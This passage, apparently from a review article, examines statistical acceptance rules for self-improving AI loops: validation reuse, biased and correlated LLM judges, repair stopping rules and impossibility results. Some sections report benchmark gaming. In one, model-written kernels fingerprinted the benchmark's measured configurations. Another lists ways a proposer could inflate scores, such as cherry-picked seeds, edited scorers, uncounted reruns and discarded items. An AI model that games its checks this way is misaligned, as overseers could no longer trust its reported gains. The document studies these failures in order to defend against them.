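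*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) combines a reused set of tasks with a locked one. Its coding agent collects written advice as it works through about 1,000 tasks in a code repository. It keeps new advice only if its score on the same 50 validation tasks rises by at least 2 points. If the verifier carries old scores forward, this allows at most 50 acceptances. Over 12 combinations of model and repository, the agent gained an average of 14.9 points on 100 separate, locked tasks, compared with 0.9 without the validation step.

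The theory provides much weaker assurance about each decision. With the paper's variance limit and up to 100 tests, a measured gain of 2 points at the first acceptance could still be a true loss of up to about 12 points at 95% confidence. The 100 locked tasks give a much tighter bound on the final result, with the true gain at most 4.8 points below the measured one. A small reused set can therefore be good enough to steer a loop while a locked set measures the result. If someone changes the loop after seeing the locked result, the next run needs a new locked set.

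### Fresh draws from a fixed pool are not new cases

If a loop draws different items each round from one fixed pool, its results still only measure performance on that pool. Suppose the pool has 200 items and a candidate with no real improvement happens to score 4 points higher on them. With a variance of 0.1 per item, a gain at least that large occurs by chance about 4% of the time. If the verifier then draws 10,000 items from the pool with replacement, the measured gain will be close to 4 points with a standard error of 0.3. The p-value will be tiny even though the candidate is no better on new cases.

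The extra draws make the estimate for the pool more precise, but the error from choosing those 200 items remains 2.2 points. ZayxShawn's loops drew from the same 40 items throughout, so their tests have this limitation. Anytime-valid tests do not remove it, because their guarantee applies to the population the draws come from, which here is the fixed pool.

New items from the same source provide evidence about new cases of the same kind. If users will bring a different kind of case, the verifier needs items of that kind.

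### Why heavily reused benchmarks held up

Reuse appears to have harmed ImageNet and a smaller public benchmark less than theory says it could. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), researchers had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes building new test sets for both benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new tests, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The paper attributes the fall to slightly harder images, not to adaptation to the old tests.

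The 2014 paper that began the field cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test sets. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) checked this in over 100 Kaggle competitions by comparing public scores with scores on test sets used only once. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) summarises their results as showing little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they don't all carry over to self-improving loops:

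- **Large test sets.** The best of 100 equally good models with independent errors and 75% accuracy would look about 0.5 points too good on 50,000 items, but 17 points too good on 40. Many loops use sets closer to the smaller size.
- **Similar models.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models which make the same mistakes give luck fewer chances to separate them. Successive edits to one system are usually similar too, so this should help a loop. Its real gains may be equally small, however.
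- **Many possible answers.** Guessing is much less effective with 1,000 image categories than with two. The same should apply to open-ended answers, but not to yes-or-no classification.
- **Limited feedback.** Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. A proposer that reads every score and failed item gets far more information.
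- **Simple changes.** *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) connects the harmlessness of ordinary reuse by research agents to how far their work can be compressed. With 100,000 possible tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a 20-token instruction can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. Counting them limits the error to about 5 points on 50,000 items, but gives no useful limit on 40.

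Results from smaller searches are mixed. A search overtunes when validation noise leads it to end with a worse choice than an earlier one. The overtuning study found no overtuning in about 60% of runs that searched over training settings. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced overtuning considerably, but it requires 25 training runs per candidate. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a greedy loop used the same 20 items to propose and judge changes, and its 24-point gain on them did not carry over fully to separate test items. The record of public benchmarks is therefore good evidence about large sets with limited feedback, but weak evidence about a loop with a few dozen items.

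### Limit what the loop can build

Restricting the candidates instead of the feedback can also make reuse safe. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure the capacity of the family of predictors that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They use the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family's members can label in every possible way. A high-capacity family can fit many sets of random labels, so success on a small sample is weak evidence of success on new cases.

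Their main theorem is that the agent keeps a learning guarantee for every possible data distribution if and only if the whole family of models it can reach has bounded capacity. For example, an agent might fit polynomials and raise their degree whenever that improves its score. A large enough sample still guarantees learning if the degree has a maximum, but without a maximum the guarantee disappears, even though each increase can look reasonable.

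Wang and colleagues turn this into a two-part rule. A candidate must belong to a family with capacity at most *K*, fixed before anyone sees the validation set, and must reduce validation error by more than 2ε + τ. The term ε bounds the measurement error across the whole family and is of order √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*). With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, however often the loop reuses the validation set. This guarantee holds even if the proposer sees the validation items, because the bound covers every predictor it is allowed to build.

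That protection takes a lot of data when agents write programs. Programs of up to 1,000 eight-bit characters can have a VC dimension of about 8,000. If the constant in the error formula is 1, the verifier would need about 800,000 validation items to bring ε down to 10 points, and it would still reject any gain below 20 points. Restricting feedback takes far less data because the verifier has to account only for the histories that the loop could produce.

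The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every data distribution, so an agent with unbounded capacity may still learn well on the data it encounters. An agent that can edit its own acceptance rule can remove the protection by raising the capacity limit or dropping the margin. Wang and colleagues therefore require the rule to be fixed, enforced from outside, or protected by another gate that preserves the same limit.

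## Find errors that repeated measurement does not remove

A significance test assumes that the measured gain is right on average. Random error, such as luck with seeds or test items, shrinks as the verifier takes more measurements. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every measurement in the same direction. If each of *n* independent measurements has bias *B* and standard deviation σ, their average typically misses the truth by

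√(*B*² + σ²/*n*).

With a bias of 3 points and a standard deviation of 10, the root-mean-square error is 10.4 points for one measurement, 3.2 for the average of 100 and 3.0 for the average of 10,000. The standard error falls from 10 points to 0.1, so the verifier ends up with a narrow confidence interval around a value that is about 3 points off.

### A useless change that passes a strict test

Suppose a language model acts as the judge, marking answers right or wrong, and that the incumbent and the candidate both truly answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either version. It also accepts 20% of the incumbent's wrong answers and 30% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate explains its mistakes more fluently. The measured scores are then

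incumbent: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%

candidate: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%.

On 5,000 shared items with a variance of 0.1 each, this 3-point gain is 6.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 1 in 100 billion. The candidate would pass even the thousandth test under the alpha-spending schedule, which requires a p-value below 1 in 20 million. The candidate would match the incumbent's score even if its true accuracy were only 65%.

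The trouble comes from the difference between the two false-acceptance rates. If the judge made errors at the same rates for both versions, the measured gain would equal the true gain multiplied by

*J* = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate.

With rates of 20% and 10%, *J* is 0.7. Real gains would look smaller and take more items to detect, but a useless change would show no gain on average.

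*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on answers that people have also marked. True accuracy is then (measured score − false-acceptance rate)/*J*, which gives 70% for both versions here. Applying the incumbent's error rates to the candidate would instead give 74% and increase the false gain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing a calibration between models without a good reason. It also warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the apparent order of two nearly equal models, and most candidates in a loop are nearly equal to the incumbent.

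The correction needs many human labels. With 300 answers from each version that humans have labelled wrong, uncertainty about the two false-acceptance rates alone gives the corrected gain a standard error of about 1.7 points. Having the judge mark more unlabelled items does not reduce this error.

### Why more votes may not help

A verifier can judge each answer several times and take the majority vote. Suppose a single vote accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If votes on the same answer are independent, both error rates fall quickly as votes are added. Now suppose the judge accepts 15% of wrong answers every time and accepts the rest on about 6% of votes. A single vote still accepts 20% of wrong answers, but the majority vote will accept at least 15% of them no matter how many votes are taken.

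| Votes | Right answers rejected, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 15.0% |

A common summary of this problem is the effective number of votes. If *M* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, their average has the same variance as that of

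*M*/(1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. This number can never exceed 1/*r*. In the shared-error example *r* is about 0.7, so nine votes are worth 1.35 and no number of votes is worth more than about 1.4.

Different models can make the same errors, so a panel of them helps less than a panel of independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave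 the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many items, but the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a different task.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate. At that correlation, the three models' effective number of votes is 1.4, meaning they provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of votes, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone. The effective number describes variance and does not predict how often a majority will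 be right.

Shared errors can also make a comparison look significant when it isn't. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent put the difference between the systems at 2.03 standard errors, but treating each pair as one observation put it at 1.52. A verifier should therefore average the votes on each item before testing. Averaging corrects the standard error, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most judges share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. To catch such mistakes, the verifier needs other evidence, such as results from running the code or checking a sample by hand.

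### When another repair does more harm than good

Some agents check and repair their own answers: a verifier votes on an answer, and a repairer rewrites it if the votes are poor. This changes one answer rather than the whole system, but the agent still has to decide when to keep what it has. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a method called VRR-Stop that accounts for errors by both the verifier and the repairer. It uses the verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, the probability *f* that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and the probability *d* that it damages a right one:

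1. Start with the share of first answers that are right.
2. Collect eight votes and use Bayes' rule to update the probability *b* that the current answer is right.
3. Calculate the expected effect of another repair, (1 − *b*)*f* − *bd*.
4. Repair the answer if this is positive, and otherwise return it. Allow at most five repairs.

The two effects balance when *b* = *f*/(*f* + *d*). In the main experiment, *f* was 0.32 and *d* was 0.79, so a repair was worthwhile only if *b*, the chance that the answer was already right, was below 29%. About 70% of first answers were right, and the verifier accepted 36% of wrong answers and rejected 18% of right ones. At these rates, an answer that gets four accept votes out of eight has a 27% chance of being right, and another repair would raise that by about 2 percentage points. An answer with five accept votes has a 75% chance, and another repair would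 lower that by about 51 points.

The experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers deliberately altered the problem statement that the repairer saw, for example by changing a number, while the verifier saw the original. Without repairs, 70.0% of answers were right. Making five repairs every time reduced this to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs. VRR-Stop's 60.6-point gain over always repairing is large mainly because always repairing did so badly, and its 2.2-point gain over never repairing was not statistically significant. When the repairer saw the correct problem, five repairs every time gave 87.5% and VRR-Stop gave 84.5%.

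VRR-Stop also scored 2.8 points higher than the same rule given the true error rates, probably because it underestimated how often the verifier accepted wrong answers and therefore stopped sooner. That error happened to help, so the result is weak evidence that the method is well calibrated.

The calculation assumes that repeated votes on an answer are independent, given whether the answer is correct. In most of the experiments, the votes came from the same model that wrote the answers, so shared errors are likely. The method also needs a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones. With one verifier whose *J* was 0.03, VRR-Stop estimated a false-rejection rate of 8% when the true rate was 61%. It kept repairing correct answers, and accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without repairs. More calibration data made the estimate worse. A simpler rule, VRR-Guard, replaced the best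 answer so far only if a new one got at least five more votes out of eight, and kept accuracy at 79.3%.

### What a condition on verification noise leaves out

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition under which a noisy loop improves on average. It applies to a system that changes its parameters in small steps. Let *g* be the direction in which true performance rises fastest, with its length showing how fast. The loop moves by a step size η times *ag* plus noise, where *a* measures how well its own scoring agrees with true performance. The expected change is positive if

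*a*|*g*|² > (η*L*/2) × (*a*²|*g*|² + σ²(generation) + σ²(verification)),

where *L* limits how sharply the performance surface curves. The left side is the benefit of moving in a good direction, and the right side is the most that curvature and noise can take away. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and η*L* is 0.1, the two noise variances together may be up to 9.75 times |*g*|². Halving the step size roughly doubles that allowance.

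The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that performance varies smoothly, steps are small, bias is negligible, and the two kinds of noise average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with *g*. If bias is not negligible, the loop can move steadily in a harmful direction, and neither smaller steps nor less noise will correct that direction.

Chojecki also proves that using *M* judges divides the verification variance by *M*, but only if their errors are independent and average zero. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, three judges would cut the variance to 71% of one judge's, compared with 33% if their errors were independent, and adding more judges would never bring it below 56%.

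In Chojecki's model, *a* also falls as the loop keeps optimising its own score. This is a rough assumption rather than a theorem, but searches over programs show how it can happen.

### Programs tuned to the benchmark's settings

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied loops in which three leading language models tried to speed up kernels on an Apple M1 Pro chip. The kernels came from two suites, one with 10 scientific-computing tasks and one with 12 cryptographic tasks. Each loop ran for 10 to 15 rounds and measured every candidate on a few configurations, such as three input sizes. It kept a candidate only if its score was strictly higher than the current program's. After the search, Gallego measured the final program on a configuration that the loop had never run.

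In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of these, or 30%, the new configuration showed no such gain or the program gave wrong results there. If the searches are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 20% to 44%. Gallego attributes the failures as follows:

| Cause | Searches |
|---|---|
| The program was tuned to the identity of the measured configurations | 9 |
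| Code that the measured configurations never ran was wrong | 2 |
| The method suited only the measured sizes or data | 3 |
| The new configuration left no room for improvement | 2 |

Gallego calls the first cause fingerprinting. In one task, every measured configuration set a parameter *d* to 2, and the winning program ran a special fast routine when *d* was 2. It was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower when *d* was 3. The instructions prohibited hard-coding configuration values, but the program did not break this rule because it read *d* at run time and then branched on it.

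No prompt asked the models to exploit the benchmark. Some replies described a change as a fast path for the benchmark case, but the promotion rule would have kept the same code whatever the reason for writing it. In another task, the winning code contained no such fast path. It doubled the measured speed but ran at a third of the original speed in a mode that used the same routine more heavily.

Repeating the measurements would not have exposed these failures. When Gallego remeasured the starting programs for three tasks limited by computing speed, their scores varied by only 0.1% to 0.6%. On a fourth task, with very short runs, scores varied by about 10%, so a 5% gain could be noise. Repeating a whole search revealed more, because a second search on the task with parameter *d* produced a different shortcut with almost the same slowdown on the new configuration.

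The 30% figure may understate the problem, because some task descriptions accidentally revealed the new configuration. Four winning programs included special code for it, and Gallego counted them as successes. In a follow-up experiment, one model's program was 2.3 times as fast as the original on the revealed configuration. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the search, the new program was 32% slower than the original. A hidden test should therefore use settings that are hard to guess, such as unusual input sizes or a different data distribution. It must also measure speed, because all nine fingerprinting programs still gave correct results on the new configuration, but eight ran slower than the original.

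### Keep the measurement out of the proposer's hands

Selection favours anything that raises the score, so the verifier must control every part of the measurement that the proposer could exploit.

**Seeds.** If the proposer reports the best of five seeds, a useless change looks 1.16 standard deviations better than it is. To prevent this, the verifier should choose the seeds after the candidate is final and count every result. It should also stop the proposer from editing seeds, which would have ruled out the seed change that autoresearch kept. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* fixes the number of seeds but runs the second and third only if the first looks promising. If half of all useless candidates look promising, the first results of that half are 0.8 standard deviations too high on average, and their three-run averages are 0.27 standard deviations too high. Judging candidates only on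 the second and third runs removes this bias.

A proposer that can edit the scoring program can raise the score without improving the system, for example by making the program rerun failures until they pass. In *Veritas* (2026), the code that generates results and the code that scores them never import each other. *VeriEvolve* (2026) stores a hash of each evaluator file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Limits on time and computing also need protection, since extra steps could act as extra attempts. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) prevents a candidate from changing its own budget of steps, the underlying model or the task tools.

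If a verifier accepts any change that scores higher than the current version, and measures both afresh each time, a useless change has a 50% chance of passing a single try but an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three. The verifier should fix the number of runs in advance and treat any rerun as another test. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) leave acceptance and budgets to code outside the model. The verifier also needs a rule for crashes, because a proposer that may dismiss a bad run as a machine fault gets a retry that isn't counted. *VeriEvolve* separates machine faults from failed tasks, and Cai and colleagues count invalid candidates as failures instead of dropping them.

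**Data splits.** Suppose a candidate fixes ten items and breaks ten. If the proposer can discard eight of the broken items as ambiguous, only two remain against the ten fixes, and the p-value falls to 0.02. The verifier should assign items to splits before the search begins, decide any later exclusions without looking at the scores, and apply them to both versions.

The verifier can correct for repeated testing only if its log includes every rejected candidate, crashed run and abandoned seed. The log also has to record what each experiment was meant to test. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* records a prediction and the result that would refute it before training starts, and locks both once the experiment runs. The proposer then can't rerun a failed experiment under a new description and count it as a first attempt.

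## Decide how strict the acceptance rule should be

A stricter rule accepts fewer false improvements but also misses more real ones, and more precise tests leave less of the budget for trying other candidates. How strict the rule should be therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often proposals help, and how much of the budget each test uses.

### A threshold worked out from costs

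Suppose a share π of proposals bring a true gain δ and the rest do nothing. Accepting a real gain is worth *B*. Accepting a useless change costs *C*, which might cover extra code to maintain or slower responses. If the error in the measured gain *x* follows a bell curve with standard error *e*, a real improvement is exp[(*x*δ − δ²/2)/*e*²] times as likely as a useless change to produce that measurement. Accepting pays on average when this ratio times π*B* exceeds (1 − π)*C*, which means when

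*x* > δ/2 + (*e*²/δ) × ln[(1 − π)*C*/(π*B*)].

For example, suppose one proposal in ten raises the score by 3 points, and the verifier compares the old and new versions on the same 400 items. If the score difference per item has a variance of 0.1, the standard error of the measured gain is 1.6 points.

| Cost of a useless change, relative to the value of a real gain | Required gain | Useless changes accepted | Real gains accepted |
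|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 points | 48% | 97% |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 10% | 74% |
| 100% | 3.3 points | 2% | 42% |
| 500% | 4.7 points | 0.2% | 14% |

Greedy acceptance is about right if accepting a useless change does almost no harm. If the harm is about 42% of the benefit of a real improvement, a 5% test is right. A rejected improvement may also come up again later, in which case rejecting it only delays the gain and the rule can be stricter.

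The same model can help decide how many items to test each proposal on. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally (*C* = *B*), using 1,600 items instead of 400 makes each proposal worth 3.3 times as much on average. But with the same amount of testing, the loop could try four times as many proposals on 400 items each and gain about 22% more in total. The larger test is better only if generating a proposal takes more compute than testing it on about 130 items.

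### The pre-registered comparison of acceptance rules

Hu and Tang compared acceptance rules over whole runs, following a written plan fixed before the first run. A language model rewrote its own instructions for 20 generations, with four rewrites in each. The main study's four settings were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K, and the 7-billion-parameter version on TREC. Each combination of setting, rule and selection-set size had eight seeds. The model learned from failures on 256 separate items, so the size of the selection set affected only the verifier's decisions. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600 items.

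Greedy acceptance ran with 16, 64 and 256 selection items, which the loop reused in every generation. Three stricter rules ran with 16 and 64:

- **McNemar's test** accepted the best candidate if its one-sided p-value was below 0.05.
- **Select-then-confirm** chose the best candidate on half the items and accepted it if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.
- **A Bayes gate** estimated each candidate's true gain, using pilot runs to judge how good proposals usually were.

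Greedy loops ended with selection scores 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy with 16 items, but only 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Larger sets also produced better systems on TREC, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points to 24.2 and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. The larger model had already gained 19.8 points with 64 items, so going from 64 to 256 added only 0.6 points. On GSM8K, the gain rose from 1.5 points to 3.1, an increase that could easily be chance.

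None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance on average. The table combines the 32 runs for each rule and test size. An acceptance counts as harmful if accuracy fell on the 600 held-out items, so the harmful acceptances include some changes whose true effect was close to zero.

| Rule | Accepted, 16 items | Harmful | Average true gain | Accepted, 64 items | Harmful | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
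| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 points | 111 | 34 | 9.3 points |
| McNemar | 3 | 0 | 2.0 points | 28 | 5 | 7.7 points |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 points | 60 | 16 | 8.6 points |
| Bayes gate | 50 | 15 | 5.0 points | 82 | 25 | 8.1 points |

With 16 items, McNemar's test avoided every harmful change but gave up most of the improvement. The Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Much of that loss was on GSM8K, where its pilot estimates came from a single run. In the other three settings, the gate averaged 0.9 points below greedy acceptance. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2.

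The study departed from its plan in some ways. Hu and Tang wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished. They also found 12 TREC questions in both the held-out set and the selection pool, but removing them barely changed the results. A more important limit is that the stricter rules used no more than 64 items, so the study doesn't show how they would compare with greedy acceptance on several hundred.

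In experiments with two published prompt optimisers, more precise tests helped when they didn't reduce the search. GEPA, which evolves instructions by reflecting on failures, had a fixed total number of evaluations. It collected 91 programs with 16 validation items but only nine with 256, and its true gain on TREC was about 19 points either way. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same pool of instructions with either number of items. Its true gain was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256, which took sixteen times as many evaluations.

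### Why PACE did better in its own tests

PACE, the sequential betting test described earlier, matched or exceeded greedy acceptance's average gain in most of ZayxShawn's experiments while accepting far fewer useless changes. The gains available in each set of experiments help explain why the two sets of results differ.

In PACE's first experiment, one available gain was so large that the rule's settings barely mattered. ZayxShawn varied the error level from 1% to 10% and the test size from 20 to 80 items, and PACE gained about 57 points every time. In the second experiment, no large gain was available, so rejecting nearly every change meant missing little improvement.

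TREC lies between these extremes. In greedy loops, the first generation produced 38% to 54% of the Qwen2.5 models' final gain. The rest came from later, smaller improvements, many of which a strict rule would reject. Banking77 was closer to PACE's second experiment. With 16 items, McNemar's test accepted nothing, so accuracy stayed at its starting level, while greedy acceptance finished slightly below it.

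Both studies used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, so the task alone can't explain the difference. In Hu and Tang's GSM8K runs with 64 items, the McNemar loops gained 2.7 points and the greedy loops lost 1.1, but eight seeds are too few to establish a difference between the two rules.

The proposers differed too. ZayxShawn used a separate language model that made one edit per round, while most of Hu and Tang's models wrote four rewrites for themselves. When a 14-billion-parameter model proposed changes for the smallest model, greedy loops with 16 items gained 26.1 points on TREC instead of 13.7. Using sixteen times as many test items with the original proposer helped less. But the stronger proposer ran only with greedy acceptance, so this doesn't show whether better proposals favour strict or lenient rules.

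Lucky incumbent scores probably matter as well. In Hu and Tang's closely monitored runs, 61% of candidates beat the incumbent on the reused items in the first generation, but only 1.7% did in generations 11 to 20. Greedy acceptance had become strict in practice, partly because real improvements had become rarer and perhaps partly because luck had inflated the incumbent's score. PACE's second experiment sampled the model's answers at random. If the loop rescored the incumbent each round, a lucky score would not have lasted, which would help explain why greedy acceptance kept making changes in that experiment.

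In a small exploratory experiment, Hu and Tang compared a betting test with adjustable bets to greedy acceptance on TREC with 64 items, using three runs in each of three setups. The betting test accepted eight changes in total, none of them harmful, while greedy acceptance accepted 43, of which 10 were harmful. Yet greedy acceptance gained more in all three setups: 17.8 points against 16.0, 21.3 against 18.8, and 15.4 against 5.9. ZayxShawn likewise warns against using PACE when improvements are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless change.

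### A strict gate for robot policies

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* reports a case where every measured selection rule did worse than not measuring at all. The experiment used eight checkpoints from one robot policy's training run, each tested in 200 episodes. Five of the ten tasks guided selection and the other five measured the result. Simulated selections from these data gave the following averages:

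| Selection rule | Success on the held-out tasks | False promotions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint | 60.0% | not applicable |
| Random search | 54.4% | not applicable |
| E-process | 53.9% | 0.067 |
| Require a gain of 8 points | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| Require a gain of 12 points | 50.0% | 0.001 |

The strictest gate made the fewest false promotions but ended 10 points below the last checkpoint, partly because it missed real improvements. The checkpoints that did best on the selection tasks also differed from those that did best on the held-out tasks, so a larger testing budget barely helped.

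Taking the last checkpoint is easiest to justify when a training run improves steadily, as this one did. The last checkpoint's advantage may also be partly luck. If the episodes were evenly divided among the tasks, each checkpoint was scored on about 100 held-out episodes, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 points. Even if all eight checkpoints were equally good, the best measured score would be about 7 points above the average, and the last checkpoint would have a one-in-eight chance of getting it.

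In another campaign from the same paper, however, always keeping the newest policy would probably have made the system worse. A policy that scored 63% in the second round remained the incumbent through round 26. Repeated tests put its success rate at 56.5%, but every later attempt still scored lower, between 47% and 55%.

### Self-play programs that dropped their gate

DeepMind faced the same choice earlier with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. After each round of training, the new network replaced the best earlier one only if it won at least 55% of the games between them (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In a 400-game match, an equally strong network would win at least 55% of games about 2.6% of the time, so this rule would be stricter than an ordinary 5% test.

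Their next program, AlphaZero, removed the gate. It updated one network continually and always used the latest version to generate games. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the same change. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that self-play can work very well without a gate, but it doesn't show that removing the gate caused the improvement, because the two programs differed in other ways.

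Later projects chose different rules. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which kept a light gate that required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games. An equally strong network would pass about 53% of the time, but one that wins only 40% of games would pass about once in 400 attempts, so the gate mainly stops serious setbacks. In *SAI* (2019), a program for a smaller Go board promoted every new network without a test and learned quickly and stably. A second run used what the paper calls weak gating, in which ten versions from each generation played the previous network and the best was promoted.

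*Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (2019) varied the win rate required to accept a new model. A threshold of 70% slowed learning too much, and 60% produced the strongest player. This result supports a moderate threshold in one setup, but it doesn't support removing the threshold in general.

Self-play may need a less strict acceptance rule than instruction rewriting because its updates usually help, which lowers the Bayes threshold described earlier. By contrast, most later instruction rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops did harm.

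### The right strictness changes during a run

Early proposals often fix the obvious problems, which leaves later ones less to improve. In the AutoSOTA logs that *Rehearse* analyses, the average successful gain shrank to about a twelfth of its early size. If the noise stayed the same, detecting gains that small would take about 144 times as many measurements.

Hu and Tang's pilot runs show that the best threshold can change so much between the first rewrite and later ones that no single significance level suits both. For the smallest model on TREC, the first rewrites improved accuracy by an average of 5.6 points, with a spread of 8.6. Later rewrites lowered it by an average of 9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. With one candidate, 16 fresh items and a variance of 0.1 per item, the Bayes threshold would be −4.7 points for the first rewrite and +11.7 points for later ones.

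A stronger model showed a similar shift. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points on TREC whatever the size of the test, because nearly all the gain came in the first generation. Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from one of the model's own improved instructions. Over eight seeds, loops with 16 test items ended 1.5 points below that starting point, while loops with 256 ended 4.6 points above it. The difference is only suggestive, partly because the researchers added four of the seeds after seeing the first results.

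The loop may also get worse at screening its own ideas. *Rehearse* asked language models to predict which of two changes would do better before either ran. When they gave a consistent answer, they were right 82.8% of the time early in a run, but only 56.9% after three or more successful changes. They also gave consistent answers more often late in the run, so the rate of consistent answers did not indicate accuracy. Showing them the outcomes of similar past attempts raised late accuracy to 83.5%. A loop that relies on such screening should therefore check its accuracy late in the run, when a larger share of poor candidates may reach the verifier.

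One response is to begin with short tests and use more items as gains shrink. Hu and Tang tried this in exploratory runs with an adaptive Bayes gate. On one computing setup, the gate gained 24.8 points on TREC, nearly as much as the 25.7 points from greedy acceptance with about four times as many evaluations. On another setup, the gate gained 16.2 points, less than the 17.8 points from greedy acceptance with the same evaluation budget. The idea is reasonable, but these runs don't show that this version works reliably.

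### No automatic rule can rule out both errors

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic rule that always reaches a decision can both accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement across all possible programs. This holds even when there is no measurement noise.

Their proof gives a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose the incumbent scores 0 and someone claims to have a perfect acceptance rule. The proof constructs a candidate that works as follows:

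1. It runs the acceptance rule on the incumbent and itself.
2. If the rule accepts the candidate, it outputs 0.
3. If the rule rejects the candidate, it outputs 1.

If the rule accepts this candidate, it accepts a program no better than the incumbent, and if it rejects the candidate, it misses an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

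The problem remains even if the verifier only has to find one real improvement instead of judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues prove that no search procedure can always do this when the proposer offers one, even if the procedure can read the proposer's code. Randomizing the rule's decisions doesn't help either if the rule must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the rule makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but one still exists.

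A rule can easily avoid accepting non-improvements by rejecting every change, or avoid missing improvements by accepting every change. A more useful way to avoid the first error is to accept a change only with a valid proof that it helps. But for the score used in the theorem, any such rule misses infinitely many real improvements.

The result concerns all possible programs, so a practical loop may still be able to improve. Moser and colleagues also prove an exception for a fixed list of proposals with a time limit on generating and running each one. The verifier can then try every proposal and return one that beats the incumbent within the limit, if one exists. The trick in the earlier proof fails here because a candidate would run out of time if it tried to run the whole verification process.

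This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count but breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though accepting each update was correct under the time limit. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the usual limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting the system with a longer one to reveal such losses.

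## Check the progress a loop reports

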